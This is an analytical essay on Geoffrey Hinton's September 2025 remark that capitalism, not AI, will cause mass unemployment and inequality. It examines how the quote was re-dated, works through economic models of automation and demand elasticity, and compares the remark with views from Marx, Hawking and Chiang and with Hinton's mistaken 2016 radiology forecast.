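# Geoffrey Hinton's argument that capitalism, not AI, is to blame for inequality in the age of AI

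## What Hinton said, and when he said it

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist whose work on artificial neural networks helped make modern AI possible. A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections between many simple units. In 1986 Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams published a paper that popularized backpropagation, a method for calculating how much to adjust each connection. Hinton worked for Google from 2013 to 2023 and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield. Journalists often call him the "godfather of AI". In recent years he has spoken often about jobs and inequality, though he is not an economist. His warnings that AI could escape human control are better known.

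In September 2025 the Financial Times published an interview in which Hinton said that "rich people are going to use AI to replace workers". He expected "massive unemployment and a huge rise in profits", which would "make a few people much richer and most people poorer". He blamed capitalism for this, saying, "That's not AI's fault, that is the capitalist system."

The passage is four sentences long. Most of it is a forecast, but it ends with a claim about causes. Hinton, who helped build the technology, says it is not to blame for the outcome he predicts.

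### Why the words often carry a January 2026 date

The quotation was already four months old when many people saw it in January 2026 and took it for news. The business magazine Fortune reported the interview on September 6, 2025, in *‘Godfather of AI’ says the technology will create massive unemployment* (Ma, 2025). A day later, Business Today published the same four sentences in India in *AI will drive profits but wipe out jobs, warns godfather of AI* (2025).

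Fortune republished its story under the same headline on January 12, 2026. The new version, Ma's (2026) *‘Godfather of AI’ says the technology will create massive unemployment*, changed little apart from the references to time ("last month" became "August 2025") and added a line at the foot giving the date of the first version. The September web address now leads to the January text, with a January date at the top of the page. The Indian broadcaster NDTV ran its own feature on the prediction on January 15, the date given in NDTV's listing *Ai Godfather*. Fortune (2026) returned to the remark in June and correctly dated it to "last September".

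Fortune has re-dated at least one other story about Hinton. *‘Godfather of AI’ says Bill Gates and Elon Musk are right* (Fore, 2025) first appeared on December 4, 2025. A nearly identical text, *‘Godfather of AI’ says billionaires like Elon Musk are right* (Fore, 2026), is dated August 16, 2026.

One copy of the September story has a web address wrongly dated May 2023. The date looks plausible because Hinton announced his departure from Google that month. But the copy has a September 2025 time stamp, quotes a podcast from June 2025, and calls Hinton a Nobel laureate, though he didn't win the prize until October 2024.

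On January 7, 2026, Hinton lectured at Hobart Town Hall in Tasmania. In its announcement, *Will Artificial Intelligence take over?*, the City of Hobart said the talk would cover how AI works, its risks to society and how people might coexist with superintelligent systems. Later that month he discussed jobs at some length on the BBC program Newsnight. According to a summary of the broadcast, Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), he argued that large companies were together spending about a trillion dollars on data centers and chips. He said subscription fees could never repay that, so the companies would have to sell other businesses tools that replace staff: "They have to replace jobs to make that money back."

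Hinton had already given this reason in the autumn for expecting the outcome he predicted in September. *'Godfather of AI' says tech giants can't profit from their astronomical investments* (Ma, 2025) reported on November 1 that Hinton thought tech giants' investments could pay off only if AI replaced human labor. At the end of December, he said on CNN that AI would become able to replace many more jobs during 2026 (Ma, 2025, *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton predicts 2026 will see the technology get even better*).

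On Newsnight he talked more about what happens afterwards. He said the companies had not thought hard enough about a world in which very many workers lose their jobs. Unemployed people buy less, he said, and a wider wealth gap brings violence and unrest. He also thought China's leaders might handle the change better than America's, since they regard the unemployed as their responsibility, while American firms leave them to the government. "If you fire too many people, it's everybody's problem," Stellar Moments quotes him as saying. News coverage of the interview mostly focused on other remarks. NDTV, for instance, led with his sadness at having helped to create something dangerous.

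### An older worry

In 2018 Hinton held nearly the opposite view, expecting AI to take over more and more routine tasks without replacing the people who did them. By 2023 he feared that it would upend the job market and take away more than drudge work. Fortune reports that when he left Google his public concerns were mainly malicious users and the loss of human control, and that by 2025 he was also talking about the economic system in which AI is used.

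Hinton gave an intermediate version of the argument in December 2024. Asked about the greatest risks of AI in the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, he began with the more immediate ones, which he said mainly involved people misusing the technology while still in charge of it. These included the replacement of "lots of jobs" and a widening gap between rich and poor, because when AI raises productivity, "it's not shared equally". He was already attributing the harm to what people do with AI, but he did not name capitalism as the cause until September 2025. A month earlier he had told Fortune that AI companies cared more about short-term profits than about the long-term consequences of their technology.

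### The rest of the interview

According to Red Hot Cyber's *Geoffrey Hinton's shocking revelations* (2025), the conversation took place over lunch. Hinton said that AI could help someone build a bioweapon. He complained that the Trump administration was unwilling to regulate AI and said that China took the dangers more seriously. He rejected the common account that he had left Google to speak freely. He said he left because he was 75 and could no longer program as well as before, and since he was leaving anyway, he could talk about the risks. He also described how a former girlfriend had used ChatGPT to explain to him "what a rat I was". He dismissed a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, saying it "won't deal with human dignity".

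Hinton's economic remarks are still serious, but they are imprecise. He was talking to a journalist and gave no figures, dates or definitions. Ma doesn't supply any either, but reports that layoffs had not spiked at the time, although openings for new graduates seemed to be shrinking. Ma also includes an exception that Hinton had made in the June podcast. He said health care would be safe because if doctors became five times as efficient, patients would simply use five times as much of their services. The FT quotation, which comes from a different conversation, doesn't mention an exempt industry.

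In the same interview, Hinton warned against predicting the future. "We don't know what is going to happen, we have no idea," he said, and "people who tell you what is going to happen are just being silly". He said the outcome "may be amazingly good, and it may be amazingly bad". Yet his passage on workers opens with "What's actually going to happen", which, taken literally, introduces the kind of prediction he called silly.

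I think the surrounding evidence favors a more generous reading, in which the caution seems to concern where AI leads in the end and the prediction concerns what companies will do with it first. Hinton drew roughly that distinction in December 2025. Fore quotes him saying that the big technology companies are "betting on AI replacing a lot of workers", and also that, ten years out, "We have no idea what's going to happen." He had argued earlier that the gains from AI would go to the rich unless governments intervened. On this reading, the September remark means roughly that we should expect these results if private owners deploy AI under the present rules. But he didn't state that condition in the remark, and most people who repeat it don't add it.

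His record also suggests treating any timetable with caution. In 2016 he predicted that AI would be reading all medical scans within five years. According to Stellar Moments, he conceded on Newsnight that he had been off by a factor of two, perhaps three, but maintained that the change was now under way.

### Wages, profits, capital

Testing the argument requires three terms from economics. *Wages* here means everything workers receive for their labor, including salaries and benefits. *Profit* is the revenue a firm has left after paying its costs, and it belongs to the firm's owners. *Capital* means the assets used in production, such as machines, software, data centers and company shares, which earn their owners an income. An AI system that answers customers' calls is capital, while the person who used to answer them supplied labor.

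The *labor share* is the fraction of national income, or of a single firm's revenue, that goes to workers as pay. For example, a hypothetical insurance company with revenue of $10 million a year pays $6 million in wages and $2 million for everything else, leaving a profit of $2 million and a labor share of 60 percent. It then rents AI software for $1 million a year and cuts its wage bill to $3 million. If revenue stays the same, profit doubles to $4 million and the labor share falls to 30 percent. Of the $3 million saved on wages, $2 million becomes profit for the company and $1 million goes to the software supplier, which has its own owners.

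The example assumes the company can keep charging the same prices. If its rivals rent the same software and charge less, customers get part of the saving. Hinton's prediction of a huge rise in profits depends on how often that happens.

A falling labor share does not by itself make workers poorer, because their total pay equals the labor share multiplied by total income, and AI may raise total income. Suppose a country's income is 100 and workers receive 60 percent of it, or 60. If income doubles to 200 while the labor share falls to 40 percent, workers get 80. With the same fall in the share, their total pay declines only if income grows by less than half, to below 150. Even when total pay rises, workers who lose their jobs can be worse off. Hinton said that most people would become "poorer", which in ordinary English is a stronger claim than saying they will fall behind the rich.

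*Income* is what a person receives over a period, such as a year, and *wealth* is what a person owns at a given moment, minus debts. A young surgeon with student loans may have a high income and negative wealth, while a retired couple in a paid-off house may have a low income and high wealth. The two kinds of inequality can change at different speeds. When investors start to expect higher profits from AI, share prices and shareholders' wealth rise at once, possibly years before anybody loses a job. Layoffs reduce income first and wealth later, as people spend their savings. Hinton has not said whether he means income or wealth by "richer" and "poorer".

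### The argument in five steps

Spelled out, the four sentences contain five claims.

1. **Owners will use AI to replace workers.** Hinton says "rich people", presumably meaning those who own firms or direct them. This is a claim about choices. A firm could also give AI to its existing staff and have them produce more, so it isn't enough to show that AI *can* do a job.

2. **This will cause massive unemployment.** Economists speak of technological unemployment when machines take over work faster than the people they displace find other work. Replacing workers leads to lasting joblessness only if new jobs appear too slowly or ask for skills that the displaced do not have. Hinton does not say what rate of unemployment would count as massive.

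3. **Profits will rise greatly.** For this to happen, owners must keep much of what they save on wages, instead of losing it to customers through lower prices. Hinton's September words also leave open whose profits will rise: those of the companies that use AI, or those of the companies that sell it. His later remarks about data centers concern the sellers.

4. **A few people will become much richer and most people poorer.** Unemployment alone would hardly do this. In 1933, at the worst of the Great Depression, about a quarter of American workers had no job, which means that about three-quarters still had one. For *most* people to become poorer, pay would also have to fall for many who keep their jobs, or they would have to lose in some other way, for instance through higher taxes or worse public services. And for the gains to go to a few, ownership of the profitable assets has to stay concentrated.

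5. **The cause is the capitalist system and not AI.** The phrase is Hinton's. It refers here to an economy in which private owners control firms, hire labor and keep the profits, subject to tax and law. The claim implies that the same machines, under different arrangements, would produce a different distribution of gains and losses.

Researchers can eventually check the first four claims against employment figures, company accounts and household surveys. The fifth claim can't be settled this way, because two people could agree about the layoffs and profits and still disagree about whether to blame the software or the rules under which its owners use it. That claim could also hold even if part of his forecast is wrong. If unemployment stayed low while profits soared and wages stagnated, Hinton would have been wrong about jobs, but that would not refute his complaint about who collects the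 gains.

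## What he meant by blaming the capitalist system

Hinton used nine words to blame the capitalist system for the outcome he predicts, and he didn't explain what he meant. He might have had any of several parts of a capitalist economy in mind.

He may be blaming ownership. A small part of the population holds most of the shares in the companies that sell or use AI. When software takes over work, income that many people used to receive as pay goes to those few as profit. On this *ownership reading*, the same software would do far less harm if workers or the public owned the companies.

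He may instead be blaming the pressure on firms to cut costs and raise profits. A manager who keeps paying fifty people for work that software can do will lose customers to a cheaper rival and investors to a more profitable one. On this *pressure reading*, kinder owners would make little difference, because they would lose customers and investors in the same way. Only a rule that applies to all competitors at once would help.

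Or he may be blaming governments for failing to tax the gains from AI and redistribute them. On this *sharing reading*, private ownership and competition could stay as they are, and the layoffs might even be welcome if the people who lost their jobs got enough of what the machines produced.

All three readings allow AI to be a cause of the harm. Fortune reports that Hinton told Senator Bernie Sanders at Georgetown University in November 2025 that many people thought "massive unemployment caused by AI" was very likely. Two months earlier he had said that it wouldn't be AI's fault. The remarks are consistent if he separates causing something from being to blame for it. A fire inspector makes the same distinction when he finds that a dropped cigarette started a fire but blames the landlord for keeping gasoline in the stairwell.

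The September wording partly supports each reading. "Rich people" suggests owners, "replace workers" suggests cost-cutting, and "a few people much richer and most people poorer" describes how the gains are shared. Hinton's other statements help narrow down what he meant, but many of them concern the danger that AI escapes human control. His views on companies and safety are only indirect evidence of his views on companies and layoffs.

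### Private ownership

In early May 2023, days after announcing that he had left Google, Hinton told the Guardian that he was a socialist and that private ownership of the media and of the "means of computation" was not good (Fortune, 2023). "Means of computation" plays on Marx's "means of production", the tools, factories and land that people need to make things.

This is the most direct support for the ownership reading, but it came more than two years before the Financial Times interview. Also, people who worry about who owns the media usually worry about influence. The owner of a newspaper or a giant data center can shape what others know and do, whether or not the business makes money.

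Hinton returned to the influence of owners in November 2026 on *Firing Line*, an American public television program. According to a Chinese translation of the interview, 观察者网's *中国对AI的理解，比美国政府要深入得多* (2026), he asked whether the public should believe experts who gave something up to warn of AI's dangers or people who say there is nothing to worry about. He said that the owners of AI companies have the vested interest, and that they are also by and large the people advising the government, which they tell not to slow them down. A month earlier, at a science festival in Tenerife, he had warned of a fascist drift in Silicon Valley, according to Alpañés's *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (2026).

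If owners can talk a government out of regulating them, they can probably talk it out of taxing them too. Concentrated ownership would help explain why the gains aren't shared. The step from regulation to taxes is an inference, because on *Firing Line* Hinton was discussing control over a dangerous technology. He mentioned jobs and taxes only in passing, as important matters that politicians were already working on.

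### Profit and competition

Hinton also used the phrase "capitalist system" in the 2023 Guardian interview, before it made headlines in 2025. He said that in the context of such a system, Google was behaving as responsibly as anyone could expect, but that it had a legal duty to do its best for its shareholders, which is very different from doing its best for everybody. He thought fairly well of Google, and his point was that this duty limited what its good intentions could achieve.

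The legal claim is too strong. American courts give directors wide discretion over how to run a business, and a company that kept its staff to protect morale or its reputation would be unlikely to lose in court. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, also hold a majority of the votes in its parent company, so outside investors can't simply remove managers they find too generous. The claim holds in a weaker form, because people who run companies do answer to shareholders, and the workers and customers who bear the consequences of their decisions have much less power over them.

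Hinton has often made a similar complaint about AI safety. The Guardian's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity*, from December 2024, reports his view that corporate profit motives alone cannot make AI safe and that governments must regulate it. In the interview that Fortune (2025) published on August 15, he said that short-term profit drives the owners, while researchers work on problems that interest them.

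Hinton's own career fits the remark about researchers. Alpañés recalls that he used to explain why he worked on AI by citing J. Robert Oppenheimer's line that when you see something "technically sweet," you go ahead and do it. Scientists feel that kind of curiosity under any economic system, so profit can't be Hinton's whole explanation of why people build AI, though it may be his explanation of what companies do with it.

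Fortune later redated the August story, as it did the one in September. The version by Rogelberg (2026), *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*, is dated March 21, 2026. The new date seems to have misled the magazine's own staff, because Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, says Hinton was making the complaint about profits "as recently as March".

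Lichtenberg was reporting on the Sana AI Summit, held in New York in late May 2026, where Hinton described a "competitive race between companies to make the smartest possible AI". He expected the race to produce AI systems that "aren't nice beings towards us". He said that someone with stock options who wanted to get to a trillion dollars quickly would build a huge computer and get on with it, while someone interested in the future of humanity might try many different bets, hoping to develop better beings. Lichtenberg presents these remarks as a continuation of the September argument and adds that capitalism is now repeating what evolution did to the human character. Hinton did make the comparison with evolution, but he was discussing the character of future AI, and the word "capitalism" is Lichtenberg's. Hinton made a similar point on *Firing Line*, saying that the big companies want the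 smartest AI because they want to sell it.

In the autumn of 2025, he applied the same reasoning to jobs. According to Fortune, he thought the big companies were betting on massive job replacement "because that's where the big money is going to be". Here he attributed the layoffs themselves to the pursuit of profit, without mentioning who holds the shares or what the government does with its tax revenue.

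### Who gets the gains

When Hinton discusses inequality, he tends to talk about sharing. In the Nobel Prize interview of December 2024, he complained that people don't share the gains from higher productivity equally. An undated report in the British socialist daily Morning Star, written after he won the prize, reports him as saying that AI will harm society if it puts large numbers of people out of work and only the rich gain from it. This implies that the same job losses might be bearable if the benefits were divided differently. In the same report, he expects AI to make almost every industry more efficient. He also says that the world needs regulations to stop people from using AI for bad things, but doesn't seem to have the political systems for it.

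Hinton had worried about politics before he left Google. Asked in March 2023 whether AI might wipe out humanity, he said it was "not inconceivable" and added that "what worries me is the political system we're in", because it needs everybody to be sensible (transcript in *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*). He was talking about extinction, but his complaint resembles the pressure reading, since a system that depends on everyone's restraint fails when somebody doesn't show it.

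His earlier support for a universal basic income also fits the reading that he objects to how wealth is shared, since a cash payment leaves the ownership of firms unchanged. His remark on Newsnight that American companies leave the government to deal with the people they fire fits this reading too.

In another interview, published by the Guardian on November 3, 2026, Hinton said that humanity might turn out to have been better off never developing AI (Booth, 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton*). A fuller account in Chinese, 虎嗅's *“AI教父”最新警告* (2026), describes the two futures he had in mind. People may get what he called radical abundance if they manage the risks, but he expects a huge gap between rich and poor, mass unemployment and a society torn apart if they fail. His misgivings about developing AI are compatible with his claim that AI is not at fault, provided he doubts that society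 will change its arrangements in time.

Of the three readings of "the capitalist system", the pressure reading has the best support. When Hinton used nearly the same words in 2023, he explained them by a company's duty to its shareholders, and in the autumn of 2025 he attributed the layoffs to the search for profit. But pressure on firms doesn't explain why most people would end up poorer, and for that part of the forecast he usually points to how the gains are shared. His September remark probably combines the two ideas, that competition for profit makes companies replace workers and that nobody makes the winners compensate the losers. The ownership reading has the least support, though he may well believe it, because his one direct statement in its favor was about the media and computing power, not jobs.

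### Greedy individuals, and Marx

Hinton also blames particular people. In the November 2026 Guardian interview he said that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who run Meta, xAI and OpenAI, understand the risks of AI but don't care, because they would rather make money. He said he didn't trust Altman at all. This accusation differs from the one he made in September 2025. Putting better people in the same jobs would help if the problem is greed, but if it is competition, they would soon face the same choices, and some would lose their companies to less scrupulous rivals. 虎嗅 argues in its own commentary on the interview that even a company that wants to spend longer on safety tests may fear that a competitor will take the market first, and that a chief executive's promise to do the right thing can't solve this.

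His stock-options remark at the Sana summit partly blames incentives and partly blames character. He began with "If I've got stock options," which puts Hinton himself in the executive's place and suggests that the pay package drives the executive's choices. But he then contrasted that person with one who cares about humanity, which is a judgment of character. Some executives do have room to choose. Zuckerberg, for example, controls a majority of the votes at Meta and could accept lower profits for years. The November remark was about catastrophic accidents, such as an attack that cuts the power supply, and was not an explanation of unemployment.

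Karl Marx drew the same distinction as Hinton between the machine and the system in the first volume of *Capital* (1867). He wrote that workers needed time and experience to distinguish machinery from capital's use of it, and to stop attacking the machines. Like Hinton, Marx didn't blame greedy individuals. In the preface, he says that he treats capitalists as representatives of economic relations, and that his approach holds individuals less responsible for those relations than any other would.

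The first disagreement is about the remedy. Marx thought that workers had to replace capitalism with common ownership of the means of production. In notes he wrote in 1875 on the program of the German workers' party, he criticized socialists for focusing on distribution as though it were separate from production. He argued that who owns the means of production determines how a society divides what it consumes. On that view, the taxes and benefits in the sharing reading would leave the cause of inequality in place.

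None of the readings of Hinton commits him to this. Even someone who holds the ownership reading could be content with cooperatives or a public stake in AI companies, operating in ordinary markets. Hinton calls himself a socialist, but that doesn't settle it, since the word covers both revolutionary Marxists and people who want high taxes and good public services alongside private business. In November 2026 he asked for regulation by an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration. Before releasing a model, companies would have to give the agency strong statistical evidence that it would do more good than harm. He compared the present approach to thalidomide, a 1950s drug that caused severe birth defects, and said that selling first and facing lawsuits later was the wrong way round. Such an agency would bind every company at once and leave all of them in private hands, which is what one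 would expect from someone worried about competitive pressure.

### Hawking and Chiang

The physicist Stephen Hawking had made a more careful version of the argument ten years earlier, in an October 2015 reply to a public question on Reddit about technological unemployment. He wrote that if machines produce everything people need, the outcome will depend on how things are distributed. Everyone could live in luxurious leisure if people share the wealth, or most could end up miserably poor "if the machine-owners successfully lobby against wealth redistribution". He thought the trend so far was toward the second outcome.

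Hawking states the condition that Hinton leaves out of the September remark, and he doesn't mention capitalism. His version is about sharing, but ownership matters in it because the machines' owners would be the ones to prevent sharing. Hinton's comment on *Firing Line* about who advises the government fits this very well. Hawking also makes no forecast about jobs, because he starts from a world in which machines already do the work.

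In March 2021 Ted Chiang, the American science fiction writer whose story was the basis of the film *Arrival*, said on Ezra Klein's New York Times podcast that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism". He thought the same was true of most fears of technology, and that the two had become so entangled that people found it hard to tell them apart. He thought corporations would use technology to put people out of work in order to cut costs and raise profits, and that no technology did this by its nature.

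So Chiang's diagnosis is close to the pressure reading, but he supported it with a thought experiment about sharing. He said people would worry much less about a new technology if the whole world were run like Denmark, with universal health care, child care and perhaps some form of basic income. Like Hinton, he moves between why firms replace workers and what happens to the workers afterwards.

### Three test cases

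Imaginary cases can show how the readings differ. The first is a bookkeeping cooperative whose 100 members own the firm and do the work. It takes in $10 million a year, spends $4 million on rent and other costs, and divides the remaining $6 million equally, so each member gets $60,000. Then the members rent AI software for $1 million a year, and it halves the labor they need. If customers keep paying the same prices, $5 million is left to divide. Everyone can work half as many hours for $50,000, which most people would consider a good bargain. We would expect this result under the ownership reading.

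But the cooperative has to compete with conventional firms. One of the same size can rent the same software, dismiss half its staff and cover its costs with $8 million a year: $4 million for rent and other expenses, $3 million for wages and $1 million for the software. If competition pushes prices down until a firm of this size can take in only $8 million, the cooperative has $3 million left to pay its members. They can share the work at $30,000 each, or keep 50 people at $60,000 and let the others go. Because they own the firm, they make that choice themselves, and some groups would much prefer shorter hours to layoffs. Ownership doesn't protect their total income, however, because customers have received the whole gain through lower prices. Hinton's 2023 remarks about Google suggest that he would expect something like this.

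Now suppose that a state-owned telephone company replaces 5,000 call-center workers with AI. The savings go to the treasury instead of private shareholders, but the 5,000 are still out of work, so private ownership can't be the whole problem. A finance ministry that demands savings can press a manager as hard as any investor. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, China's state-owned enterprises laid off tens of millions of workers because the government wanted the firms to stop losing money. Whether the former call-center workers end up poorer depends on what the state does with the savings. It could pay them generous pensions, cut everyone's phone bill or spend the money on the army.

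Hinton praised China's leaders on Newsnight for regarding the unemployed as their responsibility. That is not an argument for state ownership, because an American government could take the same view without owning any companies.

The third case is Chiang's Denmark, where a private insurer in Copenhagen replaces half of its claims staff with AI to raise its profits. Danish law makes dismissal fairly easy, so the layoffs may come as quickly as they would in Ohio. Workers with unemployment insurance can receive up to 90 percent of their former pay, subject to a cap, for up to two years, and they keep their health care. Hinton's complaint applies fully on the pressure reading but much less on the sharing reading, although he would still object that money doesn't give people back the dignity of work.

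This case also shows that "the capitalist system" may be too broad a name for what Hinton objects to. Private owners control most Danish firms, hire labor and keep the profits after tax. Sanders has often held Denmark up as a model for his democratic socialism, but in 2015 the Danish prime minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, replied that the country was a market economy, far from a socialist planned one. If Hinton mainly objects to the failure to share, his target is a set of political choices that only some capitalist countries make.

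Even Denmark might struggle with the change he predicts. Its high taxes fall mostly on personal income and what people buy, while it taxes company profits at 22 percent, close to the American federal rate of 21 percent. If AI moved a large part of national income from wages to profits, Denmark would collect less tax just when more people needed support. Some of what the Copenhagen insurer saves on wages would also leave the country as payment to an AI supplier whose owners pay taxes elsewhere.

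## Will owners replace workers, and will that cause mass unemployment?

Hinton expects owners to replace workers because he thinks the big technology companies can't recoup their AI spending any other way. "To make money you're going to have to replace human labor," Ma quotes him as saying on Bloomberg TV on October 31, 2025. Bloomberg put the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon at $360 billion for that year and expected $420 billion for the next.

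He put it a little more cautiously to Bernie Sanders at Georgetown on November 18. According to The Hoya, the university's student newspaper, he called AI that does people's work for much less "one of the main sources of money" for these companies, alongside subscription fees.

AI companies could plausibly recover their investment from what employers save on labor. Hinton puts that investment at a trillion dollars. Recovering it over five years, about as long as the chips stay useful, would take $200 billion a year, or perhaps $300 billion with electricity, staff and some profit included. A billion subscribers paying $25 a month would cover it, but most people who use chatbots pay nothing. American employers spend about $15 trillion a year on pay and benefits. If AI saved them 2 percent of that and they paid all of the savings to the AI companies, the companies would receive $300 billion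 a year.

But employers also pay for tools that make their staff more productive. A design studio with twenty employees might use new software to produce 25 percent more work, or to produce the same amount with sixteen people. If it can sell the extra designs at the old price, it will usually do better by keeping all twenty. Google and Meta can also recover some of their spending through advertising, which already brings in most of their revenue. Hinton's claim that the investments can't pay off without replacing labor is therefore too strong.

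Investors who need a return don't always get one. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid far more fiber-optic cable than their customers could use, and many went bankrupt. HSBC estimated in November 2025 that OpenAI would not make a profit until at least 2030, as Fore reports. Hinton's argument is a good explanation of what AI companies are trying to sell. Whether employers use AI to cut staff depends largely on whether they could sell more instead, and what happens to the people they cut is a separate question.

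### Tasks lost and tasks gained

Hinton is outside his field on the question of mass unemployment. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him for work on neural networks, has advised people to listen to economists about jobs and to ignore AI researchers, himself included.

Many economists analyze automation in terms of tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a set of tasks, each done by people or machines, whichever is cheaper. Demand for labor falls when machines take over tasks that people used to do (the *displacement effect*) and rises when new tasks appear that people do better than machines (the *reinstatement effect*). Automation also lowers costs, so people can buy more, and employers then need more labor for the tasks that haven't been automated.

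In the simplest version of the model, every task accounts for the same share of spending, so employers spend *s* × *Y* on labor, where *s* is the fraction of tasks that people do and *Y* is total output. Suppose people do 60 of 100 tasks and output is 100, so employers spend 60 on labor. If AI takes over 12 of those 60 tasks, *s* falls to 0.48. Spending on labor then drops to about 50 if output grows by 5 percent, returns to 60 if output grows by 25 percent, and rises to about 67 if output grows by 40 percent. New tasks can also offset the loss. If people take up 12 new tasks that replace ones machines were doing, *s* returns to 0.60, and employers spend 63 on labor even if output grows by only 5 percent.

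Mediocre automation can therefore be worse for workers than excellent automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo worry about "so-so" technologies, which are just good enough to replace people but save very little. Self-checkout machines are a common example.

The historical evidence is mixed. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of American employment over three decades to faster automation of workers' tasks, especially in manufacturing, slower creation of new tasks for workers, and slower productivity growth. But Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, cite an estimate that about 60 percent of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. They also find that new jobs often appear in different firms from the ones that lose jobs. From 1982 to 1998, as computers spread, new firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing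 firms lost almost a million. Esposito and Zhang work at micro1, an AI company, but their figures for this period come from the Census Bureau.

Hinton thinks this history is a poor guide. He considers AI "very different" from earlier disruptions because the people who lose their jobs will have no others to go to (Combs, 2025, *Bernie Sanders and 'godfather of AI' warn about unemployment*). If AI gets as smart as people, he argues, "any job they might do can be done by AI" (Higgins, 2025, *What I Learned From Bernie Sanders and Geoffrey Hinton’s Conversation on AI*). He expects AI to create some jobs, but far fewer than it eliminates. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's terms, he predicts that the reinstatement effect will fail, because AI will learn each new task as quickly as people do.

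Economists have long replied that people can keep working even if machines are better at everything, as long as the machines are scarce. Suppose an hour of computing time can produce either $500 worth of drug research or $40 worth of bookkeeping. The owner will use it for research and leave the books to a person, even if AI is better at both.

But this protects jobs better than it protects pay. Once there is enough computing power for all the research that anyone will pay for, the rest can be used for bookkeeping. If AI then does an hour of a bookkeeper's work for $2, employers have little reason to pay a bookkeeper more than that. Few people would work for $2 an hour, and minimum-wage laws would forbid it in most rich countries. So Hinton's conclusion can still hold, but only if AI is cheap and plentiful as well as smart.

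### Why Hinton exempts health care

Until AI is as smart as people at everything, the number of jobs in an industry depends partly on how much more customers buy when the price falls. If they buy much more, the industry may need as many workers as before, or more. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) credits the economist James Bessen with applying this point to AI in 2018. In his best-known example, cotton weaving, machines took over about 98 percent of the labor needed to weave a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century, yet the number of weavers grew because people bought so much more cloth.

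The *price elasticity of demand* measures this response as the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. If an industry's 100 workers become twice as productive, wages are the only cost, and competition makes firms pass the whole saving on to customers, the price halves. With a constant elasticity *e*, customers then buy 2^*e* times as much as before. Since each worker now produces twice as much, the industry needs 100 × 2^*e* ÷ 2 workers.

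| Price elasticity | Amount sold, if the price halves (100 = before) | Workers needed, if the price halves | Workers needed, if the price falls by a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 141 | 71 | 58 |
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 67 |
| 1.5 | 283 | 141 | 77 |

The last column describes an industry where pay is only half of the cost. Doubling productivity then lowers the price by only a quarter, so sales grow less and the industry sheds workers in all three cases. Keeping all 100 workers would require an elasticity of about 2.4. The example also favors workers by assuming that firms pass on the whole saving through lower prices, when some would keep part of it as profit.

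Hinton has this kind of response in mind when he exempts health care. In June 2025 he called it "much more elastic" than other industries, according to Fortune. In his example, doctors become five times as efficient and patients get five times as much care. That corresponds to an elasticity of exactly 1, at which the number of doctors stays the same.

He may be too optimistic about this. In the 1970s and early 1980s, the RAND Corporation randomly assigned American families to insurance plans that covered different shares of their medical bills. It estimated an elasticity of only about 0.2. At that figure, if doctors became five times as efficient, only 28 out of every 100 would still be needed. But the families in the experiment could generally see a doctor when they wanted one. Where patients wait months for an appointment, more efficient doctors would first have to clear the backlog, which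 an aging population adds to.

Hinton puts call centers at the other extreme. In a June 2026 interview with the Big Technology podcast, transcribed as *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he said that demand for their work is "not so elastic" and that AI will replace all of the staff. He seems right about demand, since customers have no more reason to call when calls become cheaper to answer. His interviewer objected that, according to companies selling AI for customer service, calls to human staff are getting longer because AI handles simple requests, such as password resets, and leaves people more time for difficult problems. That could save some jobs, but if AI took 70 percent of calls, the remaining ones would have to last more than three times as long to keep everyone employed.

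Hinton expects software engineering to follow call centers, with complex projects needing far fewer people (Baab, 2025, *The 'godfather of AI' says the AI jobs wipeout is just beginning*). This is much less clear than it is for call centers, because people might want a great deal more software if it became cheap.

### Radiologists, ten years on

Radiology is the best-known test of Hinton's judgment about jobs. In 2016 he said that people should "stop training radiologists now" (O'Donnell and Jones, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*). He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

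The profession has grown since. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI is killing tasks not jobs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a study that found about 12 percent more practicing radiologists in the United States in 2022 than in 2010. That growth is modest, since the population grew by about 8 percent, but the profession clearly didn't collapse. Half of the period came before Hinton's advice. A second study projects that the number will rise by another 26 to 40 percent by 2055, depending on how many training places hospitals offer.

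Demand has also risen for the people who work alongside radiologists. O'Donnell and Jones write that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 2,920 radiologic technologists, who operate the scanners, and is short of roughly 600. They run training programs for these workers, so they have an interest in describing a shortage. They also worry that AI may take over the routine work that beginners used to learn from, a problem that job growth can hide.

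On the podcast, Hinton gave two reasons for his mistake. He had overlooked that demand for health care is elastic, so doctors order more scans as AI makes them cheaper to read. He had also misunderstood the job. His model of a radiologist was a former student who, he said, "didn't particularly like people" and spent all his time interpreting images. Other radiologists discuss treatment with patients and colleagues, and some perform procedures.

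Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, with radiologists consulted on a few tricky cases. When the interviewer asked whether there would be more or fewer radiologists than today, he said he didn't know for sure. This is a considerable retreat from telling hospitals to stop training them. An American medical graduate who took his advice in 2016 would have missed the chance to qualify as a radiologist around 2021, in a profession with plenty of work.

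The error was to move too quickly from what AI can do to what will happen to a workforce, which is why it matters for the September 2025 prediction. Hinton now makes this distinction himself when he separates elastic from inelastic industries, but he leaves it out of his claim about "massive unemployment."

### Jensen Huang on tasks and purposes

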